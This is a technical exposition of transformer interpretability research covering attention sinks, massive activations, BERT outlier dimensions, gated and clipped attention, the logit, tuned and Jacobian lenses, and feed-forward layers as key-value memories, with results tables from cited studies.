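Attention weights depend only on the gaps between scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. In Llama 2 7B, for example, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that ordinary tokens mostly get negative scores and the sinks get slightly positive ones. Whatever the absolute scores, the sink's key has to match nearly every query in the text far better than other keys do.

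### Massive activations

Sun and colleagues ran short sentences through Llama 2 7B and found that at most four of roughly 40,000 numbers in the residual stream were enormous. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median size of 0.2. These massive activations occur in only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. In Llama 2 13B, MPT and GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token.

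The effect of very large activations depends on layer normalisation. Llama 2 divides each vector by the square root of its mean squared entry before computing queries, keys and values. If two entries in a vector of 4,096 numbers are 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest are about 0.2, the divisor is about 47. The two large entries become 55 and 32, and the others shrink to 0.004. Without the large entries, the others would be near 1 after normalisation. Later heads therefore receive nearly the same vector whatever word was at that position. A head can learn key weights that turn the two large coordinates into a high score, and value weights that turn them into a short vector.

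Sun and colleagues then changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Change to the massive activations | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 5,729 |
| Set to their average over 100 texts | 5.47 | 4.88 |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no damage. The last row is the most informative, because a constant can't carry information about the text. The massive activations seem to work like the constant terms, or biases, built into many networks. In Llama 2 7B, the sinks also add nearly the same thing to a head's output at every token. Calling this a "no-op" is slightly too strong, since the sinks still add a constant, but the constant doesn't depend on what the text is about.

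### Outlier dimensions in BERT

NLP researchers had already found that BERT depends heavily on a few coordinates. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) examined the learned part of layer normalisation, which multiplies each coordinate by one number and adds another. In two of BERT's 768 coordinates, both numbers were unusually large in at least half of the layers. Setting these two coordinates' numbers to zero throughout the model changed only 48 numbers but raised the fill-in-the-blank loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing the numbers for random pairs of coordinates gave a loss of 2.31. In RoBERTa, zeroing the unusually large numbers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

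Kovaleva and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT from scratch. An outlier dimension started to form after about 50,000 steps, around when the loss began to fall, but they could not explain why it formed.

BERT's outlier dimensions are related to massive activations but not identical to them. The outlier dimensions had abnormally large values at up to 95% of tokens, whereas massive activations occur at very few tokens. Llama 2 has both kinds of coordinate. Sun and colleagues found 10 coordinates in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model that are large at many tokens, and none of them contains massive activations.

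A clearer link to sinks comes from Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*. They recorded extreme values in the output of BERT's late feed-forward layers, and more than 97% of these fell on [SEP], full stops and commas. A head that they inspected put almost all of its attention on those same tokens, whose value vectors were small. Their reason for choosing that head was weak. They matched it to the most frequent outlier by coordinate number, although every head's matrices use all 768 coordinates. But they also proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on this one head:

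1. A head with nothing to add puts its weight on a common token with a short value vector.
2. Pushing all the other weights close to zero takes a large gap in scores.
3. Layer normalisation shrinks large inputs, so the feed-forward layer before it has to write very large values to produce that gap.
4. The softmax never outputs an exact zero, so training keeps pushing these values up.

The explanation covers BERT and decoders alike, and it predicts that a model with another way to switch off its heads won't develop outliers.

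### When sinks form

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found attention sinks even in small decoders, but only after effective training on enough data. Their position depended on the training data and the loss function. The paper describes a sink as a kind of key bias, which stores extra attention without contributing to the information the head moves.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, trained models with a billion parameters and counted the heads that gave the first token a weight above 0.3. After 20 billion tokens of training, 36% of heads did so if every text began with a special start token, and 10% if it didn't. After 100 billion tokens, the figures were 77% and 80%. A start token therefore makes attention sinks develop faster but isn't necessary for them.

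Peng and colleagues suggest that a model without a start token learns more slowly because its first position has to both become a sink, which needs a constant vector, and predict the second word from the first, which needs a vector that varies. With a start token, the first position makes the same prediction for every text, so its vector can stay constant.

### Different routes to the same sink

Two studies from 2026 worked out how particular models recognise the first token. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, started from the fact that GPT-2 adds a learned constant *b* to each head's queries. The score then splits into two terms:

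qᵢ · kⱼ = (xᵢ W_Q) · kⱼ + b · kⱼ

The second term doesn't involve the current token *i*, so it changes token *j*'s score by the same amount for every query. This term is exceptionally large for the first token. The first feed-forward layer turns the first position vector into a signal with huge values in three coordinates, and the key weights of later heads align these coordinates with *b*.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part by running the smallest GPT-2 on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first token in layers 4 to 11.

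| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the first token's word vector | 0.561 |
| Give the first token the second position vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Remove *b* from all queries | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
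| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, then, the sink depends on position and hardly at all on the word. The explanation is incomplete, because removing *b* leaves almost half the sink in place. It also can't hold for all models. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks occur in models without query constants, in models without feed-forward layers and in models without any position encoding.

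Llama models add no position vectors, so they need another way to recognise the first token. Peng and colleagues found it in the block on later tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, while every other token gets an average of several. Averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens them. If all value vectors have length 1 and any two have an average dot product of α², the expected squared length of a head's output is

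α² + (1 − α²) Σ pⱼ²

where *pⱼ* are the attention weights. The first token has one weight of 1, so the result is 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten others, with α² = 0.25, it is 0.325. In Llama 3.1 8B without a start token, the average length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64. The feed-forward layers then amplify the difference into a very long vector with a fixed direction, all within the first two layers.

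An intervention by Li and colleagues, which Peng and colleagues cite, supports this account. Preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens was enough to turn it into a sink, but lengthening its vector was not.

Mistral 7B seems to form its attention sink in yet another way. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the start token barely changes the sink after the first two layers, where about 95% of heads still give the first token a weight above 0.3. In Mistral, removing it cuts the share of such heads across all layers from 87% to 2%, so the sink depends on the start token itself. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a limited attention window, which prevents later tokens from attending to the first one, but they did not train matched models with and without such a window.

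### What sinks are for

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* supports the no-op explanation with a proof, at least for some tasks in which a model has to respond to a trigger and otherwise do nothing. For example, suppose a head must output zero when the trigger is absent, but every ordinary token's value vector has a 1 in the same coordinate. Any weighted average of these vectors also has a 1 there, so the head can get close to zero only by giving nearly all of its weight to a sink token whose value vector is close to zero. The argument relies on the softmax, so it doesn't mean that every transformer needs sinks.

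Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, propose a purpose at the level of the whole network. Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes their vectors alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring paints until only one colour is left. In a toy model where each layer moves every token a fraction *m* of the way towards the average, the differences between tokens after *L* layers shrink to

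(1 − m)ᴸ

of their original size. With *m* = 0.5 and 12 layers, 0.02% of the difference survives. If a sink absorbs 90% of the attention and so reduces *m* to 0.05, 54% survives. On this view, sinks act as a brake on over-mixing.

The two explanations are compatible, because an inactive head doesn't mix information between tokens. The over-mixing explanation adds a reason for so many heads to be inactive at once. But a strong sink at the first token isn't always helpful. On texts of up to 64 tokens, removing the start token raised Llama 3.1 8B's loss from 2.66 to 2.79 but lowered Mistral's from 2.44 to 2.39, even though Mistral's first-token sink had almost disappeared. These texts may be too short for over-mixing to do much harm.

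A competing view is that sinks store useful information about the input, but the first token of an ordinary decoder can't do this. Later sinks, such as the first full stop, could in principle store some, but Sun and colleagues' result with constant values makes it unlikely that the massive activations hold that information.

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on vision transformers with registers, extra tokens added to the input. The developers of registers had suggested that these tokens collect information about the whole image. When Sun and colleagues replaced each register vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and changed by at most 0.2 points in three smaller ones. So registers, too, appear to work as constants, at least for classifying images.

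Modifying a model can let its attention sink carry information. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) allowed the first token to attend to the whole prompt in one layer, without further training. Compared with step-by-step prompting alone, this raised average accuracy on four tests with images from 77.3% to 78.6% in Qwen3-VL 8B and from 67.0% to 68.3% in Gemma 3 4B. The sink also became weaker, and more attention went to the prompt. These results are evidence that the first position has unused capacity, but not that ordinary sinks carry such information.

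### Training models without sinks

If sinks exist because heads need a way to output nothing, another way of doing so should make them unnecessary. One option is to add a constant to the softmax denominator:

a(i, j) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

The extra 1 acts like a token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than one. But to keep the total weight on 1,000 real tokens down to 0.1, a head still has to give each of them a score of −9.1, far below the extra token's 0. Replacing the 1 with exp(*c*), where *c* is a sink score that each head learns, lets the real tokens keep scores of 0 when *c* = 9.1. Su and colleagues list modified softmax functions and learned attention biases among the main remedies for sinks.

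Sun and colleagues tested a richer version on a small GPT-2, in which each head learns an extra key and value that belong to no token. The model performed as well as a standard one and had no massive activations. Adding an ordinary sink token to the input did not remove the massive activations. The result may not fully hold in large models, since a learned sink did not fully replace the first token in MiniMax Sparse Attention.

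Bondarenko and colleagues tried two other changes. Their clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly past zero and cuts off the overhang, much like the gates in Voita's pruning experiment:

new weight = max(0, (1 − γ) × old weight + γ)

With γ = −0.03, any attention weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. The BERT texts had 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention gives each token a weight of about 0.008. This is below the threshold, so a head can output zero without a sink by attending to every token equally.

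The second change, gated attention, multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the current token's vector. Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT and the decoder OPT with each kind of attention. They also measured perplexity after rounding the models' weights and activations to 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. If those values have to cover −735 to 735, they are almost 6 apart, and most ordinary activations round to zero.

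| Model | Attention | Perplexity | Largest value in attention output | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT 125M | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT 125M | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| OPT 125M | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| OPT 1.3B | Standard | 12.13 | 428 | 989.6 |
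| OPT 1.3B | Gated | 12.21 | 67.2 | 29.95 |

The gate reduced outliers in both BERT and OPT, as the explanation predicts, with little or no increase in perplexity. Clipping worked very well in BERT but made OPT worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) applied a similar gate to models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and found no attention sink in them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters and lowered the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. At 128,000 tokens, beyond its training length, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, while the standard model scored 31.7.

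A gate shared by all heads also shrank the activations but left 30.1% of attention on the first token. Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, but this result means that the activations can largely disappear while the sink remains. Rizwan and colleagues found the same independence in their own models of about a million parameters. In those models, gating didn't remove the sink, but changing the training objective removed nearly all of it.

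It would be easy to conclude from the gating results that sinks are harmful. Peng and colleagues provide a good reason for doubt, because they got similar gains by forcing a sink to form. They reserved a few coordinates of the residual stream for the first token and the remaining coordinates for all other tokens. The first token is then easy to recognise without any massive activations. They trained models of a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens at three learning rates:

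| Learning rate | Standard | Gated | Forced sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 52.26 | 54.55 | 54.60 |
| 0.0004 | 53.38 | 55.36 | 55.35 |
| 0.0005 | 54.03 | 55.97 | 55.94 |

The scores are average accuracies on six tests. At the lowest rate, fewer than 1% of heads in the gated model gave the first token a weight above 0.3, against 71% in the model with the forced sink, yet the two performed equally well. An easy and reliable way to switch heads off seems to help, and whether it involves a sink matters much less, at least at this size and on these tests.

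### Sinks in diffusion models

Diffusion models produce images or text over many steps, starting from noise or masked tokens. Most of them attend in both directions, so the first position has no special status.

In the diffusion language models LLaDA and Dream, attention sinks move from step to step and often fall on masked tokens, but they still have short value vectors. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured an average value vector length of 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream.

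Zhang and colleagues then added one token that attends only to itself but that all other tokens can attend to. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 65.5% to 68.2% and improved most other scores. The token worked about as well at the end of the text as at the start. Gated attention lowered the science score to 53.0%. Zhang and colleagues had converted this model from an ordinary decoder, and they suspect that adding gates to a trained network made it unstable. Gating did improve most scores in a smaller model that they trained from scratch.

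Image models seem to depend less on their sinks. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) identified the token that received the most attention in each head of Stable Diffusion 3 at every step. It was almost never the first token and usually belonged to the text prompt. Blocking attention to it in a middle layer did not significantly affect how well 553 images matched their prompts, but it changed the images about six times as much as blocking random tokens did. Blocking the top five tokens slightly lowered a score that predicts human preferences.

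## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

A decoder normally turns its residual stream into word scores only after the last layer. In August 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tried the same conversion after every layer of GPT-2 and often got a sensible guess at the next token well before the last one. Nostalgebraist described this in a LessWrong post, *interpreting GPT*, and named the method the logit lens, after the scores ("logits") that go into the softmax. NLP researchers had already built models that predict from their middle layers, but had trained those models to do so.

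### The logit lens

Let *x* be the residual vector at one token after some layer, and U the output embedding matrix. Then

LogitLens(x) = softmax(norm(x) U)

where norm is the model's final layer normalisation. The model's actual output is

softmax(norm(x + everything that later layers add) U)

so using the lens amounts to setting all the later additions to zero. The toy model with the words "cat", "dog" and "the" shows the idea. Leaving out normalisation, the lens gives these probabilities as the vector grows:

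| Point in the model | Running total | "cat" | "dog" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | (−1, 2) | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| After the attention head | (0, 1) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| After the feed-forward layer | (2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers, the top token was often nonsense. Later it was usually a word of roughly the right kind, and by the middle layers the model's final prediction tended to rank near the top. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early prediction was "oreceptor", and later layers predicted the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early prediction was "million", and the final prediction was a comma, but the correct token was "billion".

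Some predictions appear much later. Nostalgebraist wrote one sentence about what people sometimes mean when they say "plasma", then started a second with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly continued with "plasma", but the word ranked low through almost the whole network and reached the top only in the last few layers. Nostalgebraist found this surprising, since "when people say" had already come just before "plasma" once. Induction heads, which had not yet been discovered in 2020, could explain it, because they copy a word from earlier in the text instead of building it up gradually.

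The current token seemed to vanish from view after the very first layer. Nostalgebraist measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over all tokens *v*. The divergence is zero when *p* and *q* match, and large when *q* gives almost no probability to tokens that *p* favours. When *p* was the final output, the divergence dropped sharply after one layer and then fell smoothly. Nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 immediately discards its input and works with predictions from then on.

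In an addendum prompted by readers, nostalgebraist acknowledged that this was too strong. Before the first layer, nearly all the probability is on the current token, so every plausible next token gets almost none, and the divergence went above 30. A uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8 nats (15.6 bits), so a layer could cause most of the drop just by spreading the probability out. With the input as *p* instead, the jump was far smaller. The current token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, and the first "plasma" in the other example stayed especially visible.

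### Why the lens can work and why it need not

Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why middle layers might be readable. Each layer adds to its input, so by default a vector keeps its coordinates from one layer to the next. Training also usually penalises large weights by the sum of their squares, which favours many small changes over one big one. As a rough illustration, a change of size 1 in a single layer adds 1² = 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

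Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, later found evidence for this gradual picture in Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the update pointed at least slightly toward lower loss at least 95% of the time. Skipping any single layer except the first barely raised the loss, which would be odd if each layer used its own coordinates.

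But a model's intermediate layers need not use the same coordinates as its output. A layer could rotate every vector, and later layers could undo the rotation, without changing the model's predictions. In the toy model, a quarter turn takes (2, 1) to (−1, 2). The lens would then give "the" a probability of 0.95 instead of favouring "cat", although no information has been lost. So when a layer is unreadable through the lens, we can infer little about what it contains.

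*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes shared coordinates as the lens's main assumption. This assumption often holds for the residual stream but is less reliable for vectors inside the attention and feed-forward parts, which are less directly connected to the output.

### Early exits and BERT's output layer

Engineers had models predict from middle layers to save computation, since a model can stop early on easy words, which is called early exit. *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (2019) describes translation models trained to predict at several depths, and ways to choose the depth for each prediction. These models matched a well-tuned ordinary transformer while using less than a quarter of its decoder layers. DeeBERT applied early exit to BERT in 2020.

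Early exiting is broadly the same operation as the logit lens, but it is used to answer a different question, because an early-exit model is trained to have readable middle layers and GPT-2 was not. Even with this training, the middle layers' coordinates may need some adjustment. *DEED* (2023) puts a linear layer and a normalisation between the shallow layers and a shared output layer to bring the shallow layers' vectors closer to those of the last layer.

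The closest early parallel in BERT came two months after nostalgebraist's post. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) tested which facts BERT could complete from each layer, such as "The capital of Germany is ___". They judged BERT's own masked-word output layer unsuitable for earlier layers because it had been trained only on the final layer, so they froze BERT and trained a separate output layer at each depth, starting from a copy of the original.

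Layer 10 ranked "Philadelphia" first for "Rocky Balboa was born in", but the last layer ranked it 26th. In the largest set of facts, the last layer missed 18% of those that at least one layer got right. In the other three sets, it missed about a third. Wallat and colleagues call these facts forgotten. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, though, because a fact counts as known if any one of 12 separately trained output layers gets it right.

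Starting from the original output layer helped only in the last few layers, while in the early and middle layers a random start worked about as well. This suggests that BERT's middle layers don't closely share the output's coordinates, although the extra training could also have erased an initial advantage. BERT's output layer also has a nonlinear step before the output matrix that GPT-2's lacks, so BERT has no exact equivalent of multiplying by one matrix.

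### Projecting the weights

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended vocabulary projection from the vectors a model computes to its weights. Elhage and colleagues had already made token-by-token tables for attention heads in models with one or two layers. Dar and colleagues wanted such tables for every weight matrix in a full-sized GPT-2.

The difficulty is that a head in layer 15 receives a mixed vector instead of a single word's embedding. Dar and colleagues got round this by treating the vector itself as a set of word scores. GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix E for input and output, so the scores of a vector *x* are

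s = x Eᵀ

If EᵀE is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, then multiplying *s* by E gives back *x*, apart from a constant factor. What a head adds when it attends to *x* can then be written entirely in words:

x W_OV Eᵀ ≈ constant × s (E W_OV Eᵀ)

The matrix in brackets shows how strongly each word in the incoming vector raises each word in the outgoing one. The condition on E holds for large random matrices but only roughly for trained ones. Dar and colleagues checked that the approximation is good enough in the 24-layer GPT-2 medium if one looks only at the highest-scoring words.

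They found heads whose strongest word pairs concerned gender, geography or parts of words, but they picked these heads by hand from 384. Their comparison of feed-forward keys and values was also selective. They printed examples only from pairs whose 100 top words overlapped by at least 15%, and just 5% of all pairs met that condition. (Other work had already projected the feed-forward value vectors, with clearer results.)

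Two further tests relied less on hand-picked examples. After fine-tuning a smaller GPT-2 on film reviews, Dar and colleagues projected the changes in its weights onto the vocabulary and often got words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This failed for the two kinds of weights that write directly to the residual stream, where one would most expect it to work. They also compared BERT models trained from different random starting points. Once projected onto the vocabulary, the weights of each layer in one model best matched those of the same layer in the other, while the raw weights showed no such pattern. So projecting onto the vocabulary makes separately trained models somewhat comparable, even in BERT, whose output layer is nonlinear.

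Moving vectors between models this way worked less reliably. Dar and colleagues converted GPT-2 medium's vectors into word scores and then into the smaller model's coordinates, and fed the results to the smaller model's fine-tuned top layers. Three of 11 runs classified film reviews with about 70% accuracy, and the others did no better than chance.

Dar and colleagues build on Elhage's framework and credit nostalgebraist with the residual stream view, so this line of work was not independent of the circuits community.

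### The tuned lens

The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Nostalgebraist found in 2021 that it fails on the GPT-Neo models, and Belrose and colleagues found that it also works poorly on BLOOM and OPT 125M, where the top token in more than half the layers is often the current token. This is the opposite of what nostalgebraist had seen in GPT-2.

Belrose and colleagues identified two causes. One is that later layers may add something similar whatever the text is. If the later layers of the toy model always added (2, 0), then leaving this out would make every early guess lean away from "cat". The other is that the coordinates drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned constant *b* and a learned matrix A for each layer:

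TunedLens(x) = LogitLens(x A + b)

The model itself stays frozen. A starts as the identity matrix, so before training the lens is close to the plain one. Training then minimises the average of

KL(final output ‖ TunedLens(x))

The lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction, including its mistakes, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model hasn't learned. Wallat and colleagues had instead trained their output layers on the correct words. Those layers were also much larger, with about 24 million parameters each, while A and *b* together have about 0.6 million for vectors of BERT's size. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), an NLP paper that Mor Geva co-wrote, presented a similar method at the same time.

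The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens throughout the networks that Belrose and colleagues tested. On a sample text, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B, while the tuned lens did. Belrose and colleagues also measured bias by averaging each token's probability over many texts and comparing the averages with those of the final output. The divergence for the logit lens was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different ability.

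A trained lens could score well by using information that the model ignores, so Belrose and colleagues ran a causal test:

1. They searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output. They removed a direction by replacing the vector's component along it with its average value.
2. They repeated the search for further directions at right angles to those already found.
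3. They removed each direction from the model's own residual stream, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the final output changed.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. A second test compared how the two outputs changed, for example whether both moved towards the same words. Agreement was higher in later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

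Belrose and colleagues also used the sequence of guesses to detect prompts with an inserted instruction to give a wrong answer. The detector was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a simpler method using only the vectors from one middle layer did about as well overall, and the detector clearly beat it on just one task, so decoding into words wasn't essential here.

### Whether the model uses what a lens shows

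A word can top the list at layer 10 without influencing the answer, because later layers can overwrite it. A model may also rely on information that never appears as a top word. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, states both limits. Belrose's causal test shows that the lens and the model are sensitive to similar directions, but not that the model uses each word on the list.

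Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for cases where reading and influence come apart. Nadaf took the average residual vector from prompts with 15 worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and subtracted the average from prompts with none. Adding the difference to a new prompt often makes the model do the task. Across 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, there were 72 combinations:

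- In 10, adding the vector worked more than 10% of the time, but the logit lens put the right answer among its top ten tokens in no more than 10% of cases at any layer.
- In 3, the lens showed the answer but adding the vector failed.

The vectors also projected to incoherent lists of words, even when they produced the right answer more than 90% of the time. They seem to encode instructions for a task, and those instructions need not resemble any answer.

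The 10 cases are weaker evidence against the lens than they look. Nadaf applied the lens to the model without the added vector, so the answer may not have been there to find. The test for the added vector was also easier, since it counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five. A version of the tuned lens closed only one of 14 gaps, but it could only rescale and shift each coordinate, so it could not undo a rotation. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the 10 cases, but no decoder Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five.

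### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens is based on what happens to the output when a middle layer changes slightly. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and this one averages over many texts and positions:

J = average of ∂(final vector at this or a later token) / ∂x

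JacobianLens(x) = softmax(norm(x J) U)

If J is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Because the average includes later tokens, a word can score highly when the model is likely to output it eventually, even if not next.

The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens give different results when a model has to work out an intermediate step. On one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments of words below about 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards, displacing the intermediate step, because it was trained to predict the final output.

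In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant *b*. Since *b* is the same for every text, almost none of the improvement there came from reading the vector. This doesn't undermine Belrose's results in later layers, but it shows that a lens can get better at predicting the next token without giving a better view of the computation. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting Sonnet's next token.

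Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the words the lens shows. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the vector's components for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions for that word.

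They also built vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, by averaging residual vectors over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each vector into a part that a few lens words could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. This is the best evidence so far that readable content can affect a model's answers.

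Even with this lens, a word read from the intermediate layers doesn't always affect the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Spanish passages to Sonnet 4.5, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, the same swap had little effect, and the model still wrote in Spanish.

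The method also works outside Anthropic's models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports tests on 19 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's Jacobian lens vector about halfway through the layers made that word the top candidate for 92–100% of the words tested. In Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52% at that depth and 98.7% at a later layer. These results show that the vectors can push a model towards a word, but not that the model was already using it.

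*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic requested, reports a successful replication on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 texts. The reviewer thinks the lens outperformed the logit lens mostly because it counts effects on later tokens, since versions limited to the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens. The reviewer expects false positives and recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Barez and colleagues point out that the lens still works mainly with single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write may be missing or appear only as a fragment.

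On GPT-2, the original logit lens may be the better choice. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a small test by a self-described beginner, found that the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. That agrees with Gurnee's own finding for next-token prediction, but the Jacobian lens also did worse on the next few tokens after that, where it should have an advantage. The test used at most 150 texts and no model above 355 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

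The same test showed that scoring any such lens by the rank of the correct token can be misleading. With only the largest 1% of J's entries kept, the Jacobian lens seemed to perform better in seven of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all generic filler. It scored well because it always predicted common tokens.

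## Feed-forward layers as memories that promote words

Most early studies of transformers looked at attention and neglected the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that each neuron in these layers works like an entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights detect a pattern in the text, and its output weights raise the scores of words that tend to follow that pattern. A year after this NLP work, circuits researchers wrote down the same formula for a neuron's effect on word scores, but at first made little progress with it.

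### The layer as a lookup

Geva and colleagues wrote the feed-forward layer as

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

This is the earlier formula g(x W_in) W_out with new names. Each row kᵢ of K holds one neuron's input weights, and each row vᵢ of V holds its output weights. Multiplying out gives a sum over neurons:

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well the incoming vector matches the memory key kᵢ. The function *f* turns this match into the neuron's activation, and the layer adds the memory value vᵢ, scaled by that activation, to its output. Memory keys and values are fixed once training ends, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values from the input text.

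An older kind of network, the neural memory, uses almost the same formula:

Memory(x) = softmax(x Kᵀ) V

The softmax in attention makes the weights add up to one, so a larger weight on one entry leaves less for the others. In a feed-forward layer, hundreds of neurons can be strongly active at once. If *f* replaces negative numbers with zero and no key matches, the layer adds only a constant, so it doesn't need anything like an attention sink.

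Geva and colleagues credit the comparison to *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019), which showed that replacing *f* with a softmax turns the feed-forward layer into attention over fixed vectors. Sukhbaatar and colleagues then removed the feed-forward layers from a transformer and gave its attention heads learned keys and values that aren't tied to any token. The new model predicted text about as well as a standard one. This makes the two kinds of layer look interchangeable, but it doesn't show what the memories in an ordinary transformer contain. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) mentions a 2025 study that uses the memory view to explain why feed-forward layers don't use the softmax's exponential function.

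### From two neurons to word scores

In the toy model with the words "cat", "dog" and "the", the residual vector was (0, 1) when it reached the feed-forward layer, which added (2, 0). Two neurons could produce that output as follows:

| | Memory key | Activation | Memory value | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Score for "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 3) | 3 | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | −3 |
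| Neuron 2 | (2, 1) | 1 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole layer | | | | 2 | 0 | −2 |

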